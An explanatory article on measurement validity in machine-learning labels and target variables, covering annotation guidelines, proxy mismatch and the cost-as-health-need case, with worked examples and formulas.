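# How concepts become labelled training data, and how the steps can be traced and audited

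## What are the steps between a concept and a label?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories, such as X-rays that show a fracture and X-rays that do not. Developers train a supervised classifier on examples that already have answers. Each example's answer is its label, and the quantity or category that the labels record, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, is the target variable. Some labels come from annotation, in which people or models assign an answer to each item. Others come from records made for another purpose, such as bills or arrest reports.

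Developers start with a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and run it on the examples. A training program compares each output with the example's label, scores the difference (the "loss"), and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the total. In symbols, the program searches for the function f that makes the average of loss(f(x), y) as small as possible, where x is an example and y is its label. This formula includes the label but not the concept the developers had in mind, so if the people who labelled the X-rays consistently missed hairline fractures, the model that best fits their labels will miss them too. A test on further X-rays labelled by the same people will count those misses as correct answers. Scattered mistakes do less harm because they partly cancel out over many examples. Developers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth", although the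 labels are less reliable than that name suggests.

Developers often want to capture something less visible than a fracture, such as health need, abuse or the risk of fraud. An idea like this is a concept before anyone has fixed its meaning. Several decisions lie between the concept and the labels, and each can change what the classifier detects.

### The stages of measurement

Political scientists have long had to assign numbers to ideas such as democracy, which cannot be measured directly. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides this work into four levels. The first is the background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, the explicit definition a particular researcher adopts. The third consists of indicators, the procedures for scoring, and the fourth of the scores for individual cases. Researchers also work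 backwards through the levels, since an odd score can lead them to revise the procedure, the definition, or their understanding of the concept.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted this scheme to the evaluation of generative AI systems such as chatbots, though they note that it also suits other machine-learning systems. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, have since applied it to annotation. In the adapted version, systematization produces the written definition. Operationalization is choosing a procedure that turns the definition into something people can observe and record. Application is using that procedure on actual items, and interrogation is checking whether the results mean what they should.

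A trace is a record of each decision along this route and the evidence for it. Few projects write one, but most leave scattered material that someone could later assemble into one.

| Stage | What people decide | What usually remains on record |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Which problem to tackle, and what to call it | A product brief, a policy statement, the introduction to a paper |
| Systematization | What the concept includes and excludes, and which observable signs count | A sentence or two of definition, or nothing |
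| Operationalization | Who labels, with what instructions, in what units, and how to combine their answers | Annotation guidelines, the labelling form, code |
| Application | Which items to label, and the label for each | The dataset, sometimes with each annotator's separate answers |
| Interrogation | Whether the labels are good enough, and for what use | An agreement score; seldom any notes on informal checks |

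### An invented example: abusive comments

Suppose a newspaper wants software to hide abusive comments on its articles. A reader named Maria corrects a figure in a comment on an article about interest rates, and someone replies, "Back again, sweetheart? The recipes are on page 12."

The editors begin with an everyday idea of abuse: threats, slurs, sneering, and the man who follows the same woman from article to article. They first became worried when regular readers stopped commenting. Choosing the word "abuse" already narrows that worry, because some of those readers left when nobody answered them.

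Next the editors define a comment as abusive if it insults, threatens or demeans a person or a group. This definition is the systematized concept. It is reasonable, but it applies to each comment separately. It no longer covers the man who replies to Maria under nine articles in a week, never very rudely, because the harm comes from his comments taken together.

A fuller systematization would take more than a sentence. Wallach and colleagues work through one for a related concept, text that demeans social groups. They first choose which groups to consider, then use research in linguistics and psychology to list patterns that a reader can point to, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Finally, they specify how to combine counts of those patterns into a measurement. All of this happens before anyone hires an annotator. They want this step kept separate because people who would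 struggle with code or a scoring rule can still argue about a definition. Members of the groups concerned might notice, for instance, that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

Machine-learning teams often skip this step. According to Wallach and colleagues, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, rest on definitions so loose that crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) had to rely on their own understanding to decide, for example, whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the step can be skipped entirely, with crowdworkers labelling examples according to their own understanding and a classifier trained on those labels used in place of a definition. Even a published definition may be vaguer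 than it appears. Agarwal's team rewrote an existing research definition of hate-based rhetoric in a structured form and asked an expert to grade it from 1 to 5. It scored 1 on clarity, connection to observable text and fineness of distinctions. This is one expert's opinion, and the restructuring may have caused some of the problems, since the original was in prose.

The newspaper's editors turn their definition into annotation guidelines, the written instructions that tell annotators how to choose a label. The guidelines read: "Mark 1 if the comment contains an insult, a threat, or a slur from the attached list. Otherwise mark 0. Judge the comment by itself." The editors took out the word "demeans" because annotators in a trial run could not agree on what it covered. Without that word, the guidelines no longer cover most of what is wrong with the remark about recipes.

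Practical pressure of this kind is common at the operationalization stage. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because witnesses and lawyers interrupt one another, annotators could not tell whether to mark an exchange once or three times. The team chose longer units of text to raise agreement between annotators. A claim made three times in an exchange then counted once, although, as the researcher pointed out, repetition changes its effect on listeners.

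In the next step, application, the newspaper first chooses which comments to label. This choice limits what the labels can represent. For example, a sample made up only of reported comments would contain little of the abuse that readers tolerate without reporting. Two annotators, Ana and Tom, then receive the reply to Maria. Ana marks 1 because she reads it as an insult that tells a woman to get back to the kitchen. Tom marks 0 because the comment contains nothing from the list and, as far as he knows, the paper does print recipes on page 12. The form has no box for their reasons, so these are lost.

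The classifier needs one label per comment, so the newspaper has to combine its annotators' labels, a step called aggregation. With three or more annotators, developers often take the majority label. The newspaper has two, so it needs a rule for ties. It chooses 0, because the editors would rather leave a nasty comment up than hide a fair one. The reply to Maria therefore enters the training data as 0, the same label as "Thanks, useful article", with no sign that the annotators disagreed about it.

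Before training, the editors check their labels by comparing Ana's and Tom's answers. The two agree on 95 of 100 comments, and the project goes ahead. Much of that agreement was easy to reach, because most comments under a newspaper article are plainly harmless. The comparison also measures only how often two people give the same answer, so the editors still don't know whether the labels capture abuse.

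Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the ten calculated agreement between annotators. Several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they felt they needed the figure for outsiders to accept their data. Eight also looked through a sample to see whether the labels seemed right, but they did not document or publish what they found. The interviews cover a small group, all in North America, but the published record has similar gaps. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2020 review of text collections annotated for negation, a third of which had no guidelines.

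### Reliability and validity

The newspaper confuses reliability with validity in its check. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures the concept it is said to measure.

Repetition can mean a second annotator or the same annotator on another day. The second kind of test is rare in annotation. Harvey and colleagues report a count of 56 papers that used it, among more than 80,000 in a large archive of language-processing research. The value of repeating a measurement is clearest when the results disagree. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) retell the case of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness does not change that much in a year, so the measure was picking up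 something else.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a formula for what goes into a label:

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Y is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors. β comes from the item, which might be a remark that nobody can interpret without the surrounding thread. ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as Tom's habit of reading instructions literally, and σ covers passing circumstances such as tiredness or noise. Chew and colleagues fitted their model to a dataset in which several annotators had judged the same sentences, and found evidence of all these sources of error.

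By hiring more annotators, the newspaper can average out σ, and also ρ as long as the annotators' habits differ, but not β, which affects everyone who reads the comment. The formula also assumes that each item has one true label. That may be false for contested matters such as hate speech, and Chew and colleagues offer a second version in which the true label can differ from annotator to annotator.

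Neither version protects against a bad definition. If the guidelines leave out demeaning remarks, the "true" label for the reply to Maria is 0, and perfectly careful annotators would all write 0. Labels can be highly reliable and still have low validity. For example, if a gay reader jokingly applies a slur from the newspaper's list to himself, Ana and Tom both mark 1, as instructed, and would do so again next month.

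Researchers disagree about what validity covers. Adcock and Collier limit it to how well the scores match the systematized concept. They think it is worth debating whether the definition does justice to the background concept, but separately, because a contested idea has many meanings and a measurement could be valid for one and invalid for another. By their rule, the loss of "demeans" from the guidelines is a measurement fault, since the definition contained the word, while the case of the man who pursues Maria through nine articles belongs to the debate about the definition. Wallach and colleagues also separate the two debates, but they apply the tests of validity to both. Their approach is safer for an audit, because under Adcock and Collier's rule a developer could pass by writing a definition narrow enough to fit whatever the labels record.

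On either view, validity comes in degrees and applies to a particular use of the labels more than to the labels themselves. The newspaper's data might work well enough for finding slurs but poorly for finding abuse. A later section covers the tests researchers use to tell such cases apart.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness result directly from a mismatch between a concept and its operationalization. Developers cannot observe teaching effectiveness or the risk that a defendant will reoffend, so they must assume that something observable can stand in for the concept. When they then refer to the observable thing as if it were the concept, they hide both the assumption and the source of the harm. Measurement errors also tend to differ between groups, even for height, which anyone can check with a ruler.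 On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by larger amounts.

Jacobs and Wallach base their argument on a handful of well-known cases and do not try to estimate what share of all harms it explains. They acknowledge other causes, including too little data about some groups. A valid measurement can also lead to a harmful decision. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick classed bad consequences as a measurement problem if they come from a faulty test and a social policy problem if the test is accurate. Tracing labels back to their concept helps mainly with the measurement problem.

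A proxy is a recorded quantity or judgement that developers use in place of the concept. It can leave out part of the concept, include things that don't belong to it, or measure something else instead.

Omission means the proxy leaves out part of the concept. The newspaper's labels omit condescension and persistent pursuit. Measures of democracy have had the same defect. The sociologist Pamela Paxton observed that several prominent scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage but scored countries on male suffrage alone.

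Intrusion means that the proxy includes something outside the concept, as when the slur list catches the gay reader's joke about himself. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge whose needlessly difficult wording lowers the scores of poor readers who know the subject. Once the unrelated material is in the labels, it can be very hard to remove. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a definition that groups hostile and reclaimed slurs under "profanity" cannot be used to tell them apart.

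Substitution means that the proxy measures a different thing, with its own causes. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a hiring tool that uses past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality, and so carries existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, into its judgement of quality. Health systems make a similar substitution when they use the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. The newspaper would do the same if it dropped Ana and Tom and labelled comments by whether readers had reported them, because readers also report opinions they dislike.

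One proxy can fail in more than one of these ways. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a risk score for defendants that defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records omit crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests. Messick held that every assessment suffers from omission and intrusion to some extent. Substitution overlaps with both, since salary presumably has some connection with quality, but it needs a different fix. Better guidelines can restore a missing part of the concept or keep out an unrelated one, but developers who have measured a different thing need a new target variable.

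What counts as foreign to a concept depends on how the concept is defined. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematics is an intrusion in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of "mathematical power", the broader concept that American mathematics teachers adopted as a standard. Whether the joke containing a slur is mislabelled also depends on the definition. An editor who thinks slurs have no place in the newspaper, whoever uses them, would say that the label 1 is correct, while an editor who wants to protect people from attack would call it an error. Under the newspaper's own definition it is an error, because the joke doesn't insult, threaten or demean anyone. If the editors had gone straight from the word "abuse" to a list of slurs, an auditor would have had no definition to check the label against.

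## How do developers decide what a system will predict?

The newspaper's editors could hire annotators and tell them what to look for. Many developers instead start from a database built for another purpose, such as billing or sales, and must find something in it for the system to predict. Researchers call this work problem formulation, which includes choosing the target variable and deciding whom the system will score and how people will use the scores.

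### From a good lead to a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019) studied this work at a large American e-commerce company in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months of 2017 there as a data scientist, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details, known as leads, to car dealers.

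CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff thought quality depended on the lead's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone whom the dealer buying the lead would finance. The dealers' past decisions were the obvious target variable, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.

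The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads. If a model could predict the rest, CarCorp could estimate who would get a loan. But the scores came as ranges, and suppliers drew the ranges differently, so one supplier's 476–525 might overlap another's 451–500. Market research and word of mouth indicated that approval became much more likely above 500, so the business analysts suggested predicting only whether a score was above or below that number. The team adopted this target, but too many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddled the cutoff, and the models could sort them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

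Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit range stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for the person's chance of a loan, which stood for the quality of the lead. Each step is plausible, but together they changed who would benefit. Under the first plan, CarCorp could still send someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to similar people, but under the second it would not send that person to any dealer. The first plan was not clearly fairer, since a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also learn their prejudices. The staff never openly debated the ethics of either plan, and their choice depended largely on what data was available.

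In November, after the project had ended, one of the analysts explained the failure by saying that people have thousands of reasons for bad credit, most of which the data could not capture. This explains the trouble with the last target but leaves out the first, which the team gave up because dealers would not share their decisions. An auditor who had only this explanation, or only the final specification, could easily mistake credit scores for the original aim. The researcher had notes from June, when the team was still choosing. This is a single project, which Passi and Barocas picked because the choices were especially visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics in others at the company.

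### Labels that change midway

Teams that create their own labels can also change them during a project. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) describes three patterns in teams that relied on domain experts for labelling. In principled design, a team fixes its labels and instructions before it starts. In iterative design, it expects and allows for revisions. In improvisational design, it suddenly redefines both the labels and how they are assigned, without a plan.

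*Configurations of Data Science Teams*, a later summary of this research, adds that clients sometimes imposed requirements after a team had completed a set of labels. The finished dataset is unlikely to show this. If the team keeps only the last version of its guidelines, an outsider can't tell an improvised scheme from a planned one without asking the people involved. The summary also describes a "forgettance stack", in which each step in preparing data makes people forget the weaknesses of the previous step.

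### What data scientists trade against validity

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared how data scientists chose targets across many projects. In late 2023 they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. Participants described a past project and then worked through an invented one, which let the interviewers hear reasoning that people might forget, or never write down, in a real project. Those in healthcare had to choose a stand-in for "medical acuity" from five outcomes, including death in hospital and a stay of 12 hours. One objected that a patient might spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff.

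Participants balanced five criteria. They wanted a target that captured the concept (validity), that a model could predict accurately (predictability), that colleagues could understand and maintain (simplicity), that would work in other schools or clinics (portability), and that their organization could support (resources). These criteria often conflicted. The head of an essay-scoring team gave up a potentially more valid model with several targets because the code was unreliable. A developer of maths-tutoring software did not want to test students more often, since tests take time from a crowded school calendar. A data scientist working with veterinary records settled for coarse health information so that the model could run in different clinics.

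Participants compromised on validity more readily than on predictability. One set a fixed minimum of 0.7 on a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5). Validity has no single measure, so a team can lower its standard for validity without noticing. Guerdan and colleagues call this "standard erosion" and found signs of it in several projects.

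### Five ways to change a target

When a target fell short on one of the criteria, participants tried to repair or replace it. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, a term the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used for making do with the materials at hand. They describe five strategies.

Swapping means replacing one outcome with another. A participant who wanted to predict "health complications" from diabetes started with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. Kidney damage is a complication of diabetes, so the new target still fits the concept, but it leaves out cardiovascular complications. The prediction was also partly circular. The model's inputs included kidney biomarkers closely related to the definition of the outcome, so some of its accuracy may have come from this overlap. The participant accepted this because the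 project was meant to demonstrate a prediction method, but would have worried more if the model were meant for clinical use.

Composing builds one target out of several outcomes. Another participant wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students and defined it as the gap between their grades and the grades their test scores predicted:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

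Suppose two students each have a grade average of 3.0. If their test scores predict averages of 3.5 and 2.8, they receive scores of −0.5 and +0.2, so the student who did better on the tests is rated lazier. An evening job, an illness or strict grading at their school would also lower a student's score. While teaching a freshman class, the participant noticed that students with low scores were more willing to copy homework. The participant also found that the scores matched who stayed in college and graduated. Guerdan and colleagues treat both observations as evidence of validity. The homework observation is informal but relevant. The graduation finding is weaker evidence because jobs and illness also make students drop out.

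Bridging replaces an outcome that is hard to obtain with one that is easier to obtain, and checks the substitute against the few cases where both exist. The maths-tutoring developer wanted to know whether changes to the software helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a model to estimate those scores from how students worked through an early lesson, checked the estimates against the real scores, and used the model for everyone else. The check is sound as long as the schools that shared their scores resemble those that did not.

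Refining keeps the same target but adjusts its definition. The veterinary data scientist needed a rule for deciding from clinical records which dogs had diabetes, but the vets could not supply one. The data scientist therefore drafted a rule, and a vet read the notes and picked out the dogs it had misclassified. They then revised the rule, for example by adding a white blood cell count. This took 20 to 30 rounds, and the data scientist was content to stop with about 10% of cases still mislabelled.

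Piggybacking means reusing a formulation from an earlier project. One participant proposed predicting whether applicants would average above 3.0 in college because other admissions teams had done so. The essay-scoring team borrowed the usual measure of agreement with human markers and got a model that almost never awarded the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays as many as 60 times to try to get it.

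### Definition first or data first?

Wallach and colleagues want a concept defined in writing before anyone chooses how to measure it. Guerdan and colleagues reply that this order suits researchers who can collect data to fit a definition, while most data scientists have to use existing data. They also argue that working directly with data can lead to solutions that nobody would have planned. They therefore oppose requiring developers to register a target before training a model, which they compare to blindfolding the developers.

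The two camps are closer in practice than this suggests. Adcock and Collier expect researchers to go back to the definition when the scores look odd, and Guerdan and colleagues want teams to set a minimum standard for each criterion before they begin. The two camps still disagree about whether a team may change its target after seeing how well a model predicts it.

CarCorp is a useful test of the first position because it agreed on a definition before looking for data. The team still lacked the dealers' decisions and drifted to using credit scores, but the definition gives an outsider a way to check those scores. If a good lead is someone the dealer would finance, it is an error to exclude a person with a score of 480 whom a dealer would have financed.

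A project on coeliac disease is a stronger argument for thinking before modelling. One participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study had a model that predicted test results accurately, and co-workers were keen to go ahead. The participant then realized that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the model was meant for everyone who came to a general clinic. This problem was not visible in the accuracy figures. After looking for a workaround, the participant ended the project.

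The diabetic dogs case supports improvisation. The vets could recognize a wrong label but could not write the rule in advance, so requiring a complete definition at the start would have produced a worse one. The reading project is weaker support than it first appears. Its developer called it a big success, but also said that the team would have used test scores if it had had unlimited data, so the improvised target was a workable substitute for a better measure.

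Guerdan and colleagues show that improvising can improve a target, but not how often it does. They recruited participants through their professional networks, relied on those participants' own accounts, and had no comparison group of teams that planned first. They acknowledge that many of their examples come from highly experienced people.

The reason for changing a target matters more than the timing. A vet's objection to a particular label is evidence about the concept, while poor accuracy is only evidence that the target is hard to predict. The next target may be easier to predict because it has less to do with the concept. A team can ask whether it would have made the same change if the first target had been easy to predict. The answer is yes for the dogs and probably no for the swap from heart to kidney.

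A rise in accuracy can mislead when developers have merged categories. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers merged the types into five and trained a new model, which reached 92%. The second task is easier, so the two figures are not comparable. Whether five types are enough depends on which distinctions matter to the people choosing a landing site for a rover.

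### When software picks the target

Developers now leave some of these choices to AI agents, programs built on language models that can write and run an analysis independently. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a request does not make clear what to predict. One task originally asked for the number of bicycles hired. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible but wrong column called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value". Over 51 such tasks, five agents chose the wrong column 39–63% of the time and never mentioned the ambiguity. Allowing them one question recovered much of the lost performance, but no agent reliably knew when to ask. The researchers deliberately made the columns indistinguishable, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary projects. The agents' failure to mention the ambiguity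 is more worrying, because the resulting code ran normally and users had no reason to check it.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, studied a subtler mistake. Child-welfare workers deciding whether to investigate a report about a child want to know the risk if they do nothing, but their records show what happened after past decisions. If an investigation brought help and the child was then safe, a model trained on that outcome may learn that similar children are at low risk. The workers need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with characteristics X, while the records most directly give E[Y | X], the expected outcome under past decisions. One remedy is to train only on cases that workers did not investigate. This works if the recorded characteristics account for how workers chose which cases to investigate, and if workers left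 some cases of every kind uninvestigated.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code. Without a hint, the six older models never handled the problem correctly in child welfare or healthcare, while the five newer models, available in September 2026, did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not adequately address it in their code. When given a fairly simple description of how decisions affect outcomes, they handled it correctly in close to 100% of responses. Writing down what a prediction is for can therefore help these models write correct code.

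Human review may not catch a bad choice. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their agent had been told to favour.

### Recording a target that changed

Even detailed software logs can omit how a prediction target was chosen. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents studying materials that turn heat into electricity. At 18:04:19, one agent instructed another to start but did not specify a target. Thirteen seconds later, an overview document listed the target as zT, a measure of a material's efficiency, and noted that earlier projects had used a different property. The records consulted do not show who chose zT or how.

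*Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work* (Rogers and Crisan, 2023) calls an item traceable if there is a clear account of what it is, how and when it arose, and how it has changed. For a target variable, a trace must also include the candidates that the team rejected and why. Most of this record can be compiled for CarCorp from Passi and Barocas's account. The last column is partly inferred because the staff did not discuss it.

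| Candidate target | Why the team considered it | Why the team moved on | Likely effect on borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, or whether the dealer stocks the desired car | Some staff saw these as signs of a good lead | Staff agreed that a good lead is one the dealer can finance | Favours higher earners, or people who want common cars |
| Whether a given dealer would finance the person | It matched the agreed definition | Few dealers shared their decisions | Most people have a chance with some dealer, but past prejudice carries over |
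| Credit score range | Scores weigh heavily in approval, and CarCorp had ranges for about 10% of leads | Suppliers' ranges overlapped | People with lower scores rank lower |
| Score above or below 500 | Market research suggested 500 as the threshold | The models could not separate people near the threshold | Nobody below 500 reaches a dealer |

Each entry should also give the date, the person who decided, the definition in use at the time, and whether the team had already seen a model's results. Without that last item, an auditor cannot tell whether the team was correcting the target or switching to an easier one. If the team set a minimum standard for validity, the trace should include that standard and any later changes to it.

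Existing forms cover part of this. *Healthsheet* (2022), a questionnaire for documenting health datasets, asks whether a label is a proxy, which definition its makers used where medicine has several, and which tables they computed it from. These questions cover the target the developers chose, but an auditor can also use the targets they dropped. For example, if even a few dealers had later agreed to share their decisions, an auditor could have counted how many people with scores below 500 those dealers had financed.

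## What goes wrong when a recorded quantity stands in for the concept?

CarCorp did not have the data to check its proxy. Hospitals are better able to check theirs, because their records can contain both a patient's bills and blood tests. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records to compare the future cost of care, a common proxy for health need, with patients' actual health.

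### Cost as a proxy for health need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to find the patients who will benefit most. The health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

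The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Predicting cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. It was also normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

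The researchers obtained scores, claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of conditions is itself a proxy, since it includes only what a doctor has diagnosed, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

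Their later costs, however, were nearly the same, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients with the median score. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but cost was related to illness differently in each. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care, discrimination, and distrust of the health system, but their data could not separate these. Comparing average costs alone would have hidden the problem, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540) but were also much sicker.

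In the study, Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the hospital automatically identified. The researchers then simulated a selection without the disparity by repeatedly replacing a White patient above the threshold with a less healthy Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, the study's best-known figure. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not involve a new label.

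Obermeyer and colleagues tested new labels in a separate experiment. They trained three models the same way on two-thirds of the data, then examined the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
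| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The best of these results, 26.7%, is far below the simulation's 46.5%. One likely reason is that the simulation used illnesses already on record, while a model has to predict them from the previous year's claims. Changing the label still nearly doubles the Black share of the top group, although the health system becomes somewhat worse at finding its most expensive patients.

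Human review corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

### The gap in symbols

Let Y* be the concept (need), Y the proxy (cost) and X the information available about a person. A model trained to minimize squared error on the proxy approaches E[Y | X], the average cost of people with characteristics X. The developers want E[Y* | X], the average need of those people. If need and cost are in the same units, the model's error is

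E[Y | X] − E[Y* | X] = E[Y − Y* | X]

If the average difference between the proxy and the concept is the same for every value of X, every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking of patients stays correct. The ranking goes wrong when the average difference depends on X, for instance because X includes clues to how easily a person can get to a doctor.

The harm to a group appears when people with equal scores have unequal needs. For a score s and two groups A and B, the gap is

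Δ(s) = E[Y* | score = s, group B] − E[Y* | score = s, group A]

If group B is Black patients and need is measured by the number of chronic conditions, the gap at the 97th percentile was one condition (4.8 − 3.8).

An invented example shows how such a gap affects admissions. Need is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. Each unit of need produces $100 of cost in group A but $75 in group B, whose members find it harder to get treatment. A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $6,000, and its model predicts cost perfectly.

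In group A, a cost of $6,000 corresponds to a need of 60, so the programme admits the 40% of people above that level. In group B, the same cost corresponds to a need of 80, so the programme admits 20%. At any score s, the difference in need between the groups is s/75 − s/100 = s/300, which is 20 points at the cut-off. If each group has 1,000 members, the programme admits 400 people from A and 200 from B. If it gave out the same 600 places by need, it would admit everyone above 70, or 300 people from each group. By using cost, it admits 100 people in A with needs between 60 and 70 and turns away 100 people in B with needs between 70 and 80.

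A gap at equal scores doesn't always mean that the label is at fault. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for a score that equals true quality plus random noise, with a bonus of b for a favoured group and a penalty of b for a disfavoured one. At a common cut-off, the disfavoured group's true quality exceeds the other's by

2bλ + (1 − λ)(μ_D − μ_F)

Here λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, and μ_D and μ_F are the average qualities of the disfavoured and favoured groups. If there is no bias (b = 0), but λ is 0.8 and the averages differ by 10 points, the gap is still 2 points. This is because the scores are noisy, so each person's likely quality is closer to their group's average than their score is.

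This matters for the hospital study because its Black patients were sicker on average, so noise alone could have produced some of the gap in health. But if noise were the main cause, Black patients should also have cost much more than White patients with the same score. They cost only 3–4% more at the levels Obermeyer and colleagues report. The lower spending on equally ill Black patients is more direct evidence against the label.

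### Why better prediction leaves the gap

More data brings a model's estimates closer to E[Y | X], but in the invented example that is the wrong quantity to estimate. A better model would not help either, because the programme's model already predicts cost without error.

The model passes fairness tests that use cost as the outcome. Calibration, a common test, checks whether people with the same score have the same outcome in each group, and everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 does cost $6,000. Another test compares error rates, which are zero in both groups because the model identifies everyone whose cost is above $6,000 and nobody whose cost is below it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. One reason, as the example shows, is that the test uses the same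 faulty measurement as the model.

Comparing admission rates would reveal the difference between 40% and 20%, but the developers could reply that group A does cost more. In the hospital, the same comparison would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the algorithm might have seemed to favour them.

Giving a model more information about each person can even make the result worse. Suppose the programme's model is given each person's need but not their group. If the groups are of equal size, it predicts the average cost, $87.50 per unit of need, for people in every group. The $6,000 cut-off then corresponds to a need of about 69, and the programme admits 31% of each group. This model predicts cost less accurately than the original but selects people by need.

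Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version of this result. Compare a model that uses X with one that also uses an extra feature Z, both trained on the proxy. The smaller model predicts the concept at least as well, in squared error, if

Cov(E[Y | X, Z], Y* | X) ≤ 0

The condition is that, among people who are alike on X, a higher prediction from the larger model does not go with a higher value of the concept. The invented example meets this condition because people who are alike on X have the same need. If the proxy differs from the concept only by independent noise, the usual advice holds and extra features help. Developers can't check the condition from the proxy alone because it also depends on the concept, Y*.

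Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried the idea on the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

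### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. The concept is usually the risk that a person will commit another crime, but the label is a new arrest, charge or conviction. If we set aside false arrests, the chance of an arrest is

P(arrest | X) = P(crime | X) × P(arrest | crime, X)

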